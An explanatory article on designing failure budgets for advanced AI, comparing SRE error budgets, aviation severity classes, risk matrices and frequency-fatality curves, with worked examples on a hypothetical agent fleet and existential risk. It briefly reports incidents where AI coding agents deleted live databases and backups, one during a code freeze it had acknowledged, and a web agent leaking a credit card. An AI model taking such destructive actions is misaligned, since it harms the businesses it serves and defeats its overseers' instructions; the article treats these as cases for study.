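# Severity-weighted and recoverability-weighted failure budgets for advanced AI

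## Why counting AI errors is not enough

A failure budget is the amount of failure that an organisation will tolerate over a stated period, together with a rule for what happens when failures exceed it. The best-known kind is the error budget that engineers use to run large online services, which equals 100% minus the service's reliability target. A plain error budget counts every failure equally. A budget weighted by severity or recoverability gives very little weight to a mistake that someone notices and fixes within the hour, and a great deal to one that nobody can ever undo. For advanced AI, the difficulty is deciding how to set those weights and whether the budget should allow some failures at all.

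The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Severity is how much harm a failure does, in deaths, money or another stated unit. Recoverability is the probability that a named party will undo a failure's effects, or compensate for them, within a stated time. Existential catastrophe is the extreme case on both scales. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and any collapse of civilisation or dystopia from which humanity can never recover.

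These distinctions matter more once AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent is a system with tools that let it run code, edit records or send messages. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares the failures of agents and chatbots. A user who notices an error in a chatbot's answer can discard the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. But if an agent wrongly deletes a record or sends a payment, writing a correction doesn't undo the action.

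### A fleet of agents

A hypothetical company's AI agents together take ten billion (10¹⁰) actions a year, and their failures fall into three classes. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

| Class of failure | Rate per action | Expected number a year | Cost of each | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable slips | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000,000 | $10 | $10 million |
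| Serious failures | 10⁻⁹ | 10 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Unrecoverable failures | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0001 (a 1 in 10,000 chance) | no agreed price | unknown |

A slip might be an invoice filed in the wrong folder, which a clerk moves to the right one. A serious failure might close a factory for a week. The company pays, repairs the damage and carries on. In this example, the unrecoverable failure is an existential catastrophe.

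In a typical year the fleet makes 1,000,010 mistakes, a failure rate of almost exactly 0.01%. Slips account for 99.999% of them. The company's engineers could therefore halve the failure rate by removing half a million slips and changing nothing else. The expected cost of the first two classes would fall from $110 million to $105 million, but the ten serious failures would still happen and the chance of catastrophe would still be 1 in 10,000.

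A second team might do far more valuable work by eliminating every serious failure, and get no credit for it. This would save the company $100 million a year but lower the failure rate by only one part in a hundred thousand. Nobody watching the total would notice ten fewer failures, because chance alone changes the number of slips by about a thousand from one year to the next, even if the slips are independent of one another. An increase in serious failures would be just as hard to notice. They could double, at a cost of another $100 million, while the failure rate improved.

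The same fix may reduce both minor and severe errors. For example, an agent that reads its instructions more carefully will probably make fewer of both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. On a simulated customer-service benchmark, the newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. But an AI judge graded the violations, the usable part of the benchmark had only 26 tasks, and a test that small can't measure failures that occur once in a billion actions. We can't infer from a lower failure rate alone that there will be fewer disasters, so we have to check case by case.

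The usual first repair is to multiply by severity. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the simple version:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Risk is the probability that something goes wrong times the average harm when it does. For the fleet's first two classes, the probability is about 10⁻⁴ and the average harm is about $110, so the risk is about 1.1 cents per action. This measure improves on the failure rate alone because it includes harm. But no failure in the fleet costs close to $110. Nearly all of them cost $10, and a handful cost $10 million. A fleet with the same failure rate in which every failure cost $110 would have the same risk by this formula, but its managers could plan for the year with far more confidence. Pan and colleagues think the lopsided pattern is common among AI agents, with most failures benign and some catastrophic.

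Many tests of AI agents do not use the formula and report only the share of tasks that an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues complain that this measure counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of a user's files as one failure each. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a starker case from earlier work on web-browsing agents, in which graders gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to continue a task and to one that leaked the user's credit card. Training or choosing agents by such scores does not favor declining the task over leaking the card.

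Rabanser and colleagues apply the severity formula but keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability average. They worry that averaging could make an agent look acceptable if it behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%, because its scores for consistency and other qualities would offset the harm. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which is a step towards accounting for the worst failures separately.

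### One error log, two rates of catastrophe

The third row of the table raises a harder problem. Suppose the true rate of unrecoverable failures is 10⁻¹² per action, a hundred times higher than the table lists. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then 1% instead of 0.01%. What would the company see?

Suppose an AI system makes about a million slips and ten serious failures a year. A year's error log will almost certainly be of little help in working out whether the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The log would show no catastrophe in 99 years out of 100 at the higher rate, and in 9,999 years out of 10,000 at the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only about 49.8% after a year without a catastrophe, and to about 47.5% after ten such years. If the catastrophe is human extinction,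 no one would be left to learn from the log after it happened.

Over a century the two rates lead to very different places. To survive a hundred years the fleet has to get through each of them in turn, so the chance of survival is the yearly chance multiplied by itself a hundred times. With a yearly chance of 0.9999 that gives about 99%, and so about a 1% chance of catastrophe over the century. With 0.99 it gives about 37%, and so about a 63% chance of catastrophe. (This assumes that the fleet never grows and that its failure rates never change. Real fleets do both.)

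Engineers often express reliability in "nines": a service that works 99.99% of the time has four of them. The fleet as a whole has four nines, which might reasonably please a manager. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a forum post, argues that society's dependence on AI calls for stricter standards than any past technology has met. One commenter replied that "the question is what we want many nines on". In the example, going from twelve nines to fourteen on a kind of event that has never appeared in the log reduces the chance of at least one such event in a century from 63% to 1%. This arithmetic supports the post's description of a perfect track record as "necessary yet insufficient".

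Large samples of real behaviour reach the same limit much sooner. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that its customers' agents took through its models. At the fictional fleet's rates, a sample of that size would contain about a hundred slips. It would contain no serious failure 999 times out of 1,000, and an unrecoverable failure would be even less likely to appear. Anthropic found that most of the actions were low in risk, but warned that such averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

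### Severity and recoverability come apart

The worst outcomes are both severe and irreversible, but most irreversible actions are not severe. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as apparently irreversible, and its example was an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Anthropic's model Claude classified each call separately, without seeing the wider system around it. If the fleet resembled that sample, it would take 80 million irreversible actions a year. Nearly all of them would be correct, and most of the mistaken ones would require only an apology. A budget that gave every irreversible action the maximum weight would run out within the first few minutes of the year.

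A failure can also be severe but recoverable. Bostrom described a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that for many individuals and persecuted groups such an event would be the end. Whether a catastrophe is recoverable therefore depends on whose recovery is counted, which is why the definition of recoverability names a party and a budget has to specify which one it means.

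Whether an AI error can be reversed may depend on who attempts the recovery, as a case from April 2026 shows. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in a single call, and a 30-hour outage followed. The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data but later did, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS could therefore have honestly logged the same action as "unrecoverable" on the first day and "recovered" later. Restoring the data still could not undo the harm that the outage had done to customers.

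Railway later broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. That change makes the next mistaken command easier to undo, but it does not make any agent less likely to send one. Different people work on preventing errors and on making them recoverable, and they use different means, which is a good practical reason to keep the two quantities separate.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, build this separation into a five-level scale for agents' actions. The scale covers what someone could restore or compensate after an action. They leave harm to a different assessment, because an action that someone can later compensate may still do serious damage in the meantime. Exact restoration, on their account, requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the party that acted can restore that state without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen the changed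 state or acted on it. PocketOS would have failed the second requirement, since restoration depended on Railway. A leaked document fails the third even if backups exist.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) combines severity and recoverability in a single severity scale for agents' actions. An action's grade depends on how reversible it is, whether its effects reach beyond the user's own files and accounts, and whether it gives someone else new access. A single scale is easier to report and rank by, and it may be enough for comparing agents under attack. But it loses too much information for a failure budget, because two failures can earn the same grade when one calls for better backups and the other for tighter limits on the agent's access.

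Separate scales have a drawback too, because recoverability is hard to judge. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi report that one of them reviewed 148 of the tools in their registry with the help of an AI system, and his ratings matched the draft ratings for only 75. He judged the effects of 67 of the others to be harder to undo than the draft had. Waghmare and Sufi do not regard this as a measure of accuracy, and it could hardly be one with a single reviewer who was also an author, but it does suggest that two careful readings of the same tool can easily differ. At the largest scale, the uncertainty may remain even after the event. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) observes that someone living just after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent.

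To set a budget for the fleet, the company therefore has to answer three questions that the failure rate doesn't settle. Should a $10 million failure count a million times as much as a $10 slip, as the dollar figures imply, or should it count by some other multiple? How much should the chance of repair reduce the charge for a failure, when the people on the spot may be as wrong about that chance as Railway first was? And should unrecoverable failures share an account with the others? Suppose the company prices a catastrophe at $1 trillion. The third row of the table then adds $100 million to the expected yearly cost, the same as the serious failures, and everything fits into one total. But in a single total, savings in one row can offset losses in another. If the company eliminated all of its slips, it would save $10 million, and it could then let the yearly chance of existential catastrophe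 rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000 without increasing the total. A separate account for unrecoverable failures would rule out that trade.

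## Error budgets in site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is Google's name for having software engineers run its large online services. Google explained how error budgets work in a 2016 book on SRE and a later workbook. The mechanism needs something to measure, a target, a budget, a way to track how fast the budget is used, and a policy for when it runs out.

The measurement is called a service level indicator. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the workbook, recommends dividing the number of good events by the number of all events, which gives a figure between 0% and 100%. For a website, that could be successful page requests divided by all page requests. This requires a definition of success. In the chapter's worked example, a mobile phone game, a request counts as failed if the server returns an error code in the 500s and as successful otherwise.

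The target, or service level objective (SLO), is the lowest value of the indicator that the company will accept over a period, usually a quarter. The budget is whatever remains:

error budget = 100% − SLO

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's original book on site reliability engineering, gives the example of a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a 99.99% target. The service can return 250 errors a day and still meet that target. A 99.99% target measured in time allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year. Google mostly counts requests because its services run in many places at once and some part of them is almost always up.

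The burn rate is how fast failures use up the budget, relative to the pace that would exhaust it exactly at the end of the period. Google gives the example of a service with 3 million requests over four weeks and a 99.9% target, which has a budget of 3,000 errors, or about 107 a day. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it. If all 1,500 occur in one day, the burn rate that day is about 14, and at that pace a full budget would last two days. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), a USENIX article, describes watching for both fast and slow burns so that engineers can catch a problem before it does real harm.

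Under the policy, developers may release new versions of the software while some budget remains. Once outages have used it up, Google temporarily halts releases and puts more work into testing and making the system sturdier. A gentler policy slows releases down, or reverses recent ones, when the budget is nearly gone. Outages count even when nobody on the team caused them, as when a network fails. For the target to affect releases, the reliability engineers also need the authority to stop a launch.

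A clear instruction may not be enough to stop an AI agent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze. The agent had acknowledged an instruction not to touch the live system, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze.

### Why the target is below 100%

Google judges its developers largely on how quickly they ship, and its reliability engineers on how rarely the service breaks. Developers therefore push for more releases, and the engineers resist. Google concedes that the informal compromises between such teams may reflect little more than who negotiates better. With an error budget, both teams work from one number from the monitoring system. Developers can take more risks while the budget is large. When it is nearly gone, they ask for more testing themselves, because running out would stall their launch.

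Google also regards reliability well above the target as waste. It describes the target as "both a minimum and a maximum", since engineers who beat it by a wide margin could have spent the effort on new features. A further improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and the return can be tiny. For a service with $1 million in revenue, where every request is worth the same, going from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in $900. Users may not notice the difference, because their internet providers typically have error rates of 0.01% to 1%. Software changes also cause more outages than anything else, so a team that wanted a perfect record would have to stop improving its service.

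### The agent fleet on a quarterly budget

The company with the agent fleet could adopt the same scheme. Suppose it sets a target of 99.98% successful actions each quarter. The fleet takes 2.5 billion actions a quarter, so the budget is 500,000 failures. The company can expect about 250,000, nearly all of them $10 slips, so it will finish a typical quarter with half its budget unused. By Google's reasoning, the company is being too careful and should let its agents do more.

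That conclusion is reasonable for the slips alone. They are all about the same size, and a clerk usually finds and corrects them. The company could work out in advance what even a terrible quarter would cost, and last quarter's misfiled invoices don't make this quarter's any harder to bear. A plain count relies on all of these facts, and they don't hold for the fleet's other failures.

An error budget counts failures regardless of how much each one costs. If the 250,000 failures left in the budget were all factory closures at $10 million each, they would cost $2.5 trillion and the company would still be within its budget. Google acknowledges that requests differ in importance even on an ordinary website, where failing to sign up a new user matters more than failing to check for new email in the background, but it finds the overall success rate a reasonable approximation in many cases. That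 is believable when the most important request matters perhaps a thousand times as much as the least important one, but the fleet's serious failures cost a million times as much as its slips.

The count also has to be up to date. A monitoring system records a failed page request immediately, whereas an auditor may not find a misfiled invoice until the quarter has closed and a new budget has begun. The fleet takes about 27 million actions a day, so if a fault stays hidden for a month, the agents will take more than 800 million actions before anyone counts it against the budget.

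A release freeze makes sense when the damage is easy to reverse, but after an existential catastrophe it comes too late to protect anything. A user who gets an error page can reload it, and the freeze makes the next error less likely. If a factory closes for a week, the company pays for the lost time, and the freeze may prevent another closure.

Outages also have an upper limit. The worst a website can do in a quarter is fail every request, which at a 99.99% target is 10,000 times its error budget, and its owners can put a figure on that loss. An AI agent has no such limit, because a single action can do harm far out of proportion to the number of requests the fleet handles or to the company's value.

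The easiest assumption to miss is that the budget refills each quarter, however bad the last one was. This is reasonable for a website, whose users mostly come back, and for the fleet's slips. It is reasonable for the serious failures only while the company earns enough to absorb $100 million a year. It is not reasonable for the chance of an existential catastrophe, because that risk accumulates. Allowing a 1 in 10,000 chance every year is how the fleet reached about 1% over a century. Capping the total risk for the century would require a budget that never refills.

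### Where Google stops counting

*Embracing Risk* includes a case where counting errors alone would be misleading. A hypothetical app that stores people's contacts could have two failures that produce the same number of errors. In one, profile pictures sometimes don't load. In the other, the app shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Google's engineers would fix the pictures quickly, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down for the leaked contacts while engineers find the bug and clean up.

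Taking a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day offline for an hour would fail about 104,000 of them, more than 400 times the daily allowance of 250. Google would thus accept a very large number of small failures to prevent a few additional serious ones. The leak might not even have counted as a failure, because under the rule from the phone game, a page that displays a stranger's contacts without an error code is a success.

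Google's *Data Integrity*, another chapter of the book, similarly contrasts downtime with permanent data loss. A target of 99.99% uptime allows about an hour of downtime a year, which is probably better than most users expect. But if 99.99% of the bytes in a two-gigabyte file are intact, up to 200 kilobytes are garbled, which in most cases makes a program or database useless.

Fast detection and repair turn what would be a permanent loss into downtime, which an error budget can handle. Suppose a file becomes corrupt once a year. If nobody can restore it, its owner has lost it. If engineers detect the corruption before the owner does and restore the file within half an hour, the owner loses only that half hour of access, and the file is available for 99.99% of the year.

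Google therefore concentrates on recovery. It keeps deleted data for a while before destroying it, makes backups, and runs regular checks for corruption. It warns that synchronised copies are no substitute for backups, because a mistaken deletion will usually spread to all of them. It also insists on rehearsing restores, since a backup may have been broken for months before anyone needs it.

In February 2012 Google Music began running a new version of the program that removed tracks after users had deleted them. It also removed tracks that users had kept, and Google learned of the problem only when a user complained a month later. The program had by then wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references, affecting 21,000 users. Google had 436,223 of the tracks on tape, and needed about a week and more than 5,000 tapes to restore them. The other 161,000 had been removed before Google backed them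 up. Most were shop-bought or promotional tracks, which Google could replace with the shop's copies. The rest could be recovered only from users' own copies, so Google prompted their devices to upload them again.

Engineers often set two targets for this kind of failure. The University of Washington's *Data Integrity* slides define the recovery point objective as the limit on how much data a company may lose, and the recovery time objective as the limit on how long it may take to bring the data back. Both matter to users. Google describes an email provider that told its customers their messages were gone, then found several days later that it could recover them. By then many customers had set up accounts elsewhere.

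Falzone and Sloss argue that error budgets worked well for web services that stored little, but that privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations now require "error budgets of zero". This is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier advice that 100% reliability is the wrong target. A budget of zero is also not much use as a budget, because nobody can spend it and it gives no warning before the first breach. Zero makes more sense as a design goal, and Falzone and Sloss turn to a different method, which involves looking for hazard states, or conditions of the whole system in which bad luck would lead to a loss.

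In 2021, a program at Google calculated from faulty data that an important service needed far less computing capacity than it was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. The cut then caused a significant outage. The danger was present throughout the delay but produced no errors to count. The rewritten second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on this sort of safety engineering.

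### Error budgets for AI agents

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, extend the error budget from a service's uptime to an agent's decisions:

B = (1 − SLO) × N

N is the number of decisions, and B is the number of bad ones the company will tolerate. Hallucinated actions, policy breaches, steps outside the agent's authority and cost overruns all count against B. Where Google would freeze releases, Telukunta and colleagues let the agents do more unsupervised while plenty of the budget remains and add human review as it shrinks. This suits agents better than a release freeze because an agent can start failing without a new release.

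This budget, like the fleet's, ignores the size of a failure, so a $10 overrun and a $10 million policy breach each use up one unit. Telukunta and colleagues require a person to approve high-consequence actions beforehand, so the protection against the worst failures comes from outside the budget. Their three empirical studies cover published failures, available tools and public deployments, so they do not test whether the budget makes agents safer.

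Google's own engineers treat the error budget as only one of several factors in assessing risk. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a system that checks the risk of every action an agent proposes on Google's live services. The check considers the state of the error budget, current deployments, active incidents and the time of day. If the risk looks high, the system sends the action to a person for approval, even if the agent would normally act alone. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) likewise lists error-budget consumption, reversibility and "blast radius" (how far the damage spreads) as parts of an agent's risk budget.

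*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) tests, in simulation only, what happens when agents are stopped after losses appear. Fifty purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company will tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss. A price alert then prompts many of them to buy at once. With only a limit on each agent, losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. The paper then adds a circuit breaker that halts every agent once observed losses reach $250,000. This reduced total losses to 1.03 times the tolerated amount when the breaker registered each loss instantly, but only to 2.2 times when it registered them after a delay as long as the burst of buying.

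The good result also depended on small purchases. No purchase could exceed a fifth of the limit, so a breaker that acted immediately could not overshoot by much. Observing failures instantly doesn't help if a single failure can exceed the entire limit.

The two researchers also simulated a campaign of risky actions spread over three budget periods. Because the budget refilled each period, 72% of the campaign got through. A single budget covering all three periods either shut down the work or made no difference.

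### What carries over to irreversible failures

The organisational parts of Google's scheme carry over well to advanced AI because they don't require failures to be small or frequent. A company can agree on a limit before it is under pressure to launch, write down what will happen at that limit, and give somebody the power to enforce it. It can also count a failure against the budget no matter whose fault it was.

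For an irreversible failure, the freeze must come earlier, blocking the action before the agent takes it. When humanity's survival is at risk, the budget must not refill each quarter, and teams must not be free to loosen the target. Google allows a team that is struggling to launch new features to lower its SLO, which enlarges its budget. If that is a mistake on a website, users will soon complain, but a company that relaxed its limit on catastrophic risk could go decades without any sign that it had been wrong.

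Google's view of excess reliability applies only partly to an AI fleet. Safety work costs money and delays useful things, so a company can in principle do too much of it. But while a website's engineers can see that they have beaten their target, the fleet's managers can't treat a year without a catastrophe as unspent budget, because it is almost no evidence that the risk is low.

Neutral measurement is the hardest part to replace. Google's two teams could stop arguing because a monitoring system counted the errors. A budget for a catastrophe that hasn't happened has to use estimates of its probability instead. Some of the people making those estimates want to launch, so the result may again depend on who negotiates better.

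## Weighting failures by severity

### Severity classes in civil aviation

An error budget charges the same for every failure. Civil aviation instead sorts failures into classes by severity and gives each class its own maximum frequency. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft manufacturers, sets out the limits for large airliners:

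| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

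From minor upwards, failures in each class must be a hundred times rarer than those in the class before, so a catastrophic failure must be a million times rarer than a minor one. The FAA also puts the top limit into words: nobody should expect a given catastrophic failure to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. (Regulators reached 10⁻⁹ by sharing out a total for the whole aircraft among its possible catastrophic failures.)

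Each class has its own limit, so a manufacturer can't make up for a dangerous rudder with a more reliable entertainment system. Under the same rule, the company with the agent fleet couldn't offset a higher chance of catastrophe with a million fewer slips.

The company couldn't copy the numbers, though. Its agents take ten billion actions a year, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per action would permit ten a year. The top class is also very broad. A crash that kills five people and one that kills 500 both count as catastrophic, which matters little for aircraft because an airliner holds a limited number of people. For AI, the same class could include both an explosion at one factory and the extinction of humanity.

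In addition to probability calculations, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself because the analysis is uncertain. For some evacuation equipment, it accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of probabilities, because too many different things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely each one is. This is a useful precedent for AI, where many of the probabilities are at least as hard to calculate.

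### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines a rating for how often a failure happens with a rating for how bad it is, and gives each combination a priority. Companies like it because they can fill it in without precise data. Suppose the fleet's managers rate both things from 1 to 3 and multiply the ratings:

| Rating | Failures a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 100 | Under $1,000 |
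| 2 | 100 to 100,000 | $1,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Over 100,000 | Over $1 million |

Slips and serious failures both score 3 (3 × 1 and 1 × 3), although the serious failures cost the company ten times as much over the year.

The matrix can also put failures in the wrong order. Suppose the agents lose 80 large orders a year at $500,000 each and send 200 duplicate refunds at $2,000 each. The lost orders score 2 and cost $40 million a year, while the duplicate refunds score 4 and cost $400,000. A manager who started with the highest score would fix the refunds first, even though the lost orders cost a hundred times as much.

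Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of both faults in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of a matrix from a US military standard that puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. Cox also proved that the colours in a matrix reflect an underlying numerical ranking only under certain conditions, contrary to the widespread belief described in Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009).

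Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards that are less severe the more frequent they are, because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The fleet fits this description, since its common failures are minor and its rare ones are ruinous. Real AI agents probably fit it too, if Pan and colleagues are right that most of their failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

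A failure budget has to keep a running total, and the scores in a risk matrix can't be added. Two failures that score 2 don't add up to one that scores 4, so managers couldn't tell how much of the budget they had used. Defenders of risk matrices reply that nobody should use one for calculations. They say a matrix helps people in a meeting discuss the same hazards in the same terms, and gives a rough order of priority when there is no time or data for anything better. They also object that critics test the matrix without the expert judgement that normally accompanies it. Cox himself asked for caution and careful explanation, not abolition. The defenders' points are fair for a workshop, but they don't make the matrix suitable for a failure budget.

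### Frequency–fatality curves

Regulators of chemical plants and similar sites have a more exact tool. A frequency–fatality curve, or FN curve, shows how many times a year a site can expect an accident that kills N or more people, for every value of N. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the site is too dangerous if its curve rises above the line at any point. The usual formula for the line is:

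F(N) = C / Nᵃ

F is the permitted yearly frequency, and C is the value of F for accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent a determines how quickly F falls as accidents get larger. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if a = 1, and a hundred times rarer if a = 2. *Flood risk evaluation*, an online engineering text, calls a line with a = 1 risk neutral and a line with a = 2 risk averse.

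If a site's accidents lie exactly on a line with a = 1, those that kill between 10 and 100 people cause as many deaths in an average year as those that kill between 100 and 1,000, because the larger ones are rarer in exact proportion to their size. This is what "neutral" means here. If a = 2, the larger group may cause only a tenth as many deaths as the smaller.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposed a single point rather than a line. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (since withdrawn), which covered such sites, assumed that this point lies on a line with a = 1, which makes C equal to 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01. For industrial sites in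 the Netherlands, *Flood risk evaluation* gives a criterion of C = 10⁻³ and a = 2 for each installation.

The table extends both lines to the death of everyone alive:

| Deaths (N or more) | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | About 10⁻¹² | About 10⁻²³ |

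The Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British one at 50 deaths and about 80 billion times stricter at 8 billion deaths. Almost all of the gap at 8 billion deaths comes from the exponent, which regulators chose with chemical plants in mind.

### Do the lines mean anything at 8 billion deaths?

Nobody could check whether a company had met either limit. The British figure corresponds to one extinction in about 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch figure is far smaller than the chance of an error in the safety calculation.

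The evidence behind the lines also comes from much smaller accidents. HSE based its criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If it may not carry over from a refinery to a dam, there is little reason to apply it to an event that kills 160 million times as many people as the accident it describes. TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards* lists a cut-off in probability or consequences among the features that define a limit line, so a regulator can also decide where the formula stops applying.

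N also can't exceed the number of people alive, so the curve leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Many people consider the loss of those future lives the main loss in an extinction. HSE noted in 2001 that there was no agreed weighting for "the fear of affecting future generations in an irreversible way".

The British extrapolation is still a useful test of consistency. With a = 1, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths stays the same along the line. Someone who accepts the limit for a chemical plant, but would let an AI company run a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction, is accepting about 80 million times as many expected deaths from that one kind of event, and needs to explain why. They might make the relevant arguments that advanced AI offers much greater benefits than a chemical plant, or that it would prevent other disasters. HSE does let people tolerate risks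 in return for benefits, but it allows risks above its limit only for exceptional reasons.

The Dutch extrapolation is much less useful because it depends on squaring 8 billion, and the people who chose the exponent weren't considering numbers that large.

### One large accident or many small ones

The choice of exponent comes down to whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

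Many people react as though deaths in a single disaster are worse than deaths that happen one at a time. A disaster can shock a whole country, while single deaths on building sites go almost unnoticed outside the victims' families. British policy allows for this reaction. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, on the law governing major accident hazards, quotes legal guidance on deciding whether a safety measure costs too much for the good it does. Under that guidance, the decision should take into account the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

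Concentrated failures are also harder to respond to. A thousand fatal accidents spread across a country and a year leave its hospitals and rescue services working, but a single accident on that scale could overwhelm them, and people who would otherwise have survived would die. AI failures could have the same effect if many organisations rely on one model, because they would all lose it at once and none could take over another's work.

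Some specialists also favour extra weight for large accidents. Momal's *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* develops an idea that Farmer, a pioneer of nuclear safety, introduced alongside a well-known diagram of accident risks. Momal's version goes beyond expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and is meant for cases like nuclear power, where people can reduce the likelihood of an accident but not its severity. He surveyed a panel of nuclear safety professionals, and their answers tended to support Farmer. This is modest evidence, because people who spend their careers preventing nuclear accidents may well care more about large accidents than other people do.

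The main objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that each victim loses just as much however many others die at the same time. The extra weight can also mean accepting more deaths. Suppose a regulator can afford to make a paper mill or a gas terminal safe, but not both. The mill has ten accidents a year that each kill one person. The terminal has one accident a century, which kills 100. Over a century, the mill kills 1,000 people and the terminal 100. A regulator who follows a line with a = 2 in effect weights each accident by the square of the number of deaths. The mill scores 10 × 1² = 10 a year and the terminal 0.01 × 100² = 100. The regulator therefore fixes the terminal, and over a century 900 more people die than if it had fixed the mill.

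HSE eventually moved away from the extra weight and made the expected number of deaths its preferred measure. It reported in the withdrawn guidance that research had questioned the use of an explicit mathematical aversion to large accidents. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on safety policy, Dutch rules for industrial hazards give extra weight to large accidents, but Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count deaths linearly. The thesis argues that people who press for uniform criteria are confusing fairness with efficiency.

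Much of the case for giving large accidents extra weight rests on harms besides the immediate deaths. If a large accident would also overwhelm hospitals or destroy trust in the regulator, an analyst can estimate those effects and add them to the accident's severity. The exponent can then stay at 1, and others can check the reasons for the higher figure.

This is especially important for existential catastrophe. Eight billion people dying at once is worse than the same number dying over many decades, as nearly everyone now alive will, because no one would be left to rebuild or have children. An exponent chosen for chemical plants represents this difference in recoverability poorly.

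### Severity scores for AI agents

AI does not yet have an agreed severity scale comparable to aviation's. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list judging severity and likelihood among the areas with unresolved problems, and observe that most AI risk management standards predate today's general-purpose systems. Existing scales for agents mostly come from research papers.

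Rabanser and colleagues give one of the more detailed examples. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model than most of those under test, read the record of each agent's run and score every error from 0 to 10. They then converted the scores into three weights:

| Judge's score | Judge's label | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Informational | No real error | None |
| 1.5–3 | Low | Wrong output, recoverable problems | 0.25 |
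| 3.5–5.5 | Medium | Repeated failures, excessive use of resources | 0.25 |
| 6–8 | High | Exposed personal data, security problems | 0.5 |
| 8.5–10 | Critical | Destructive operations, data loss | 1 |

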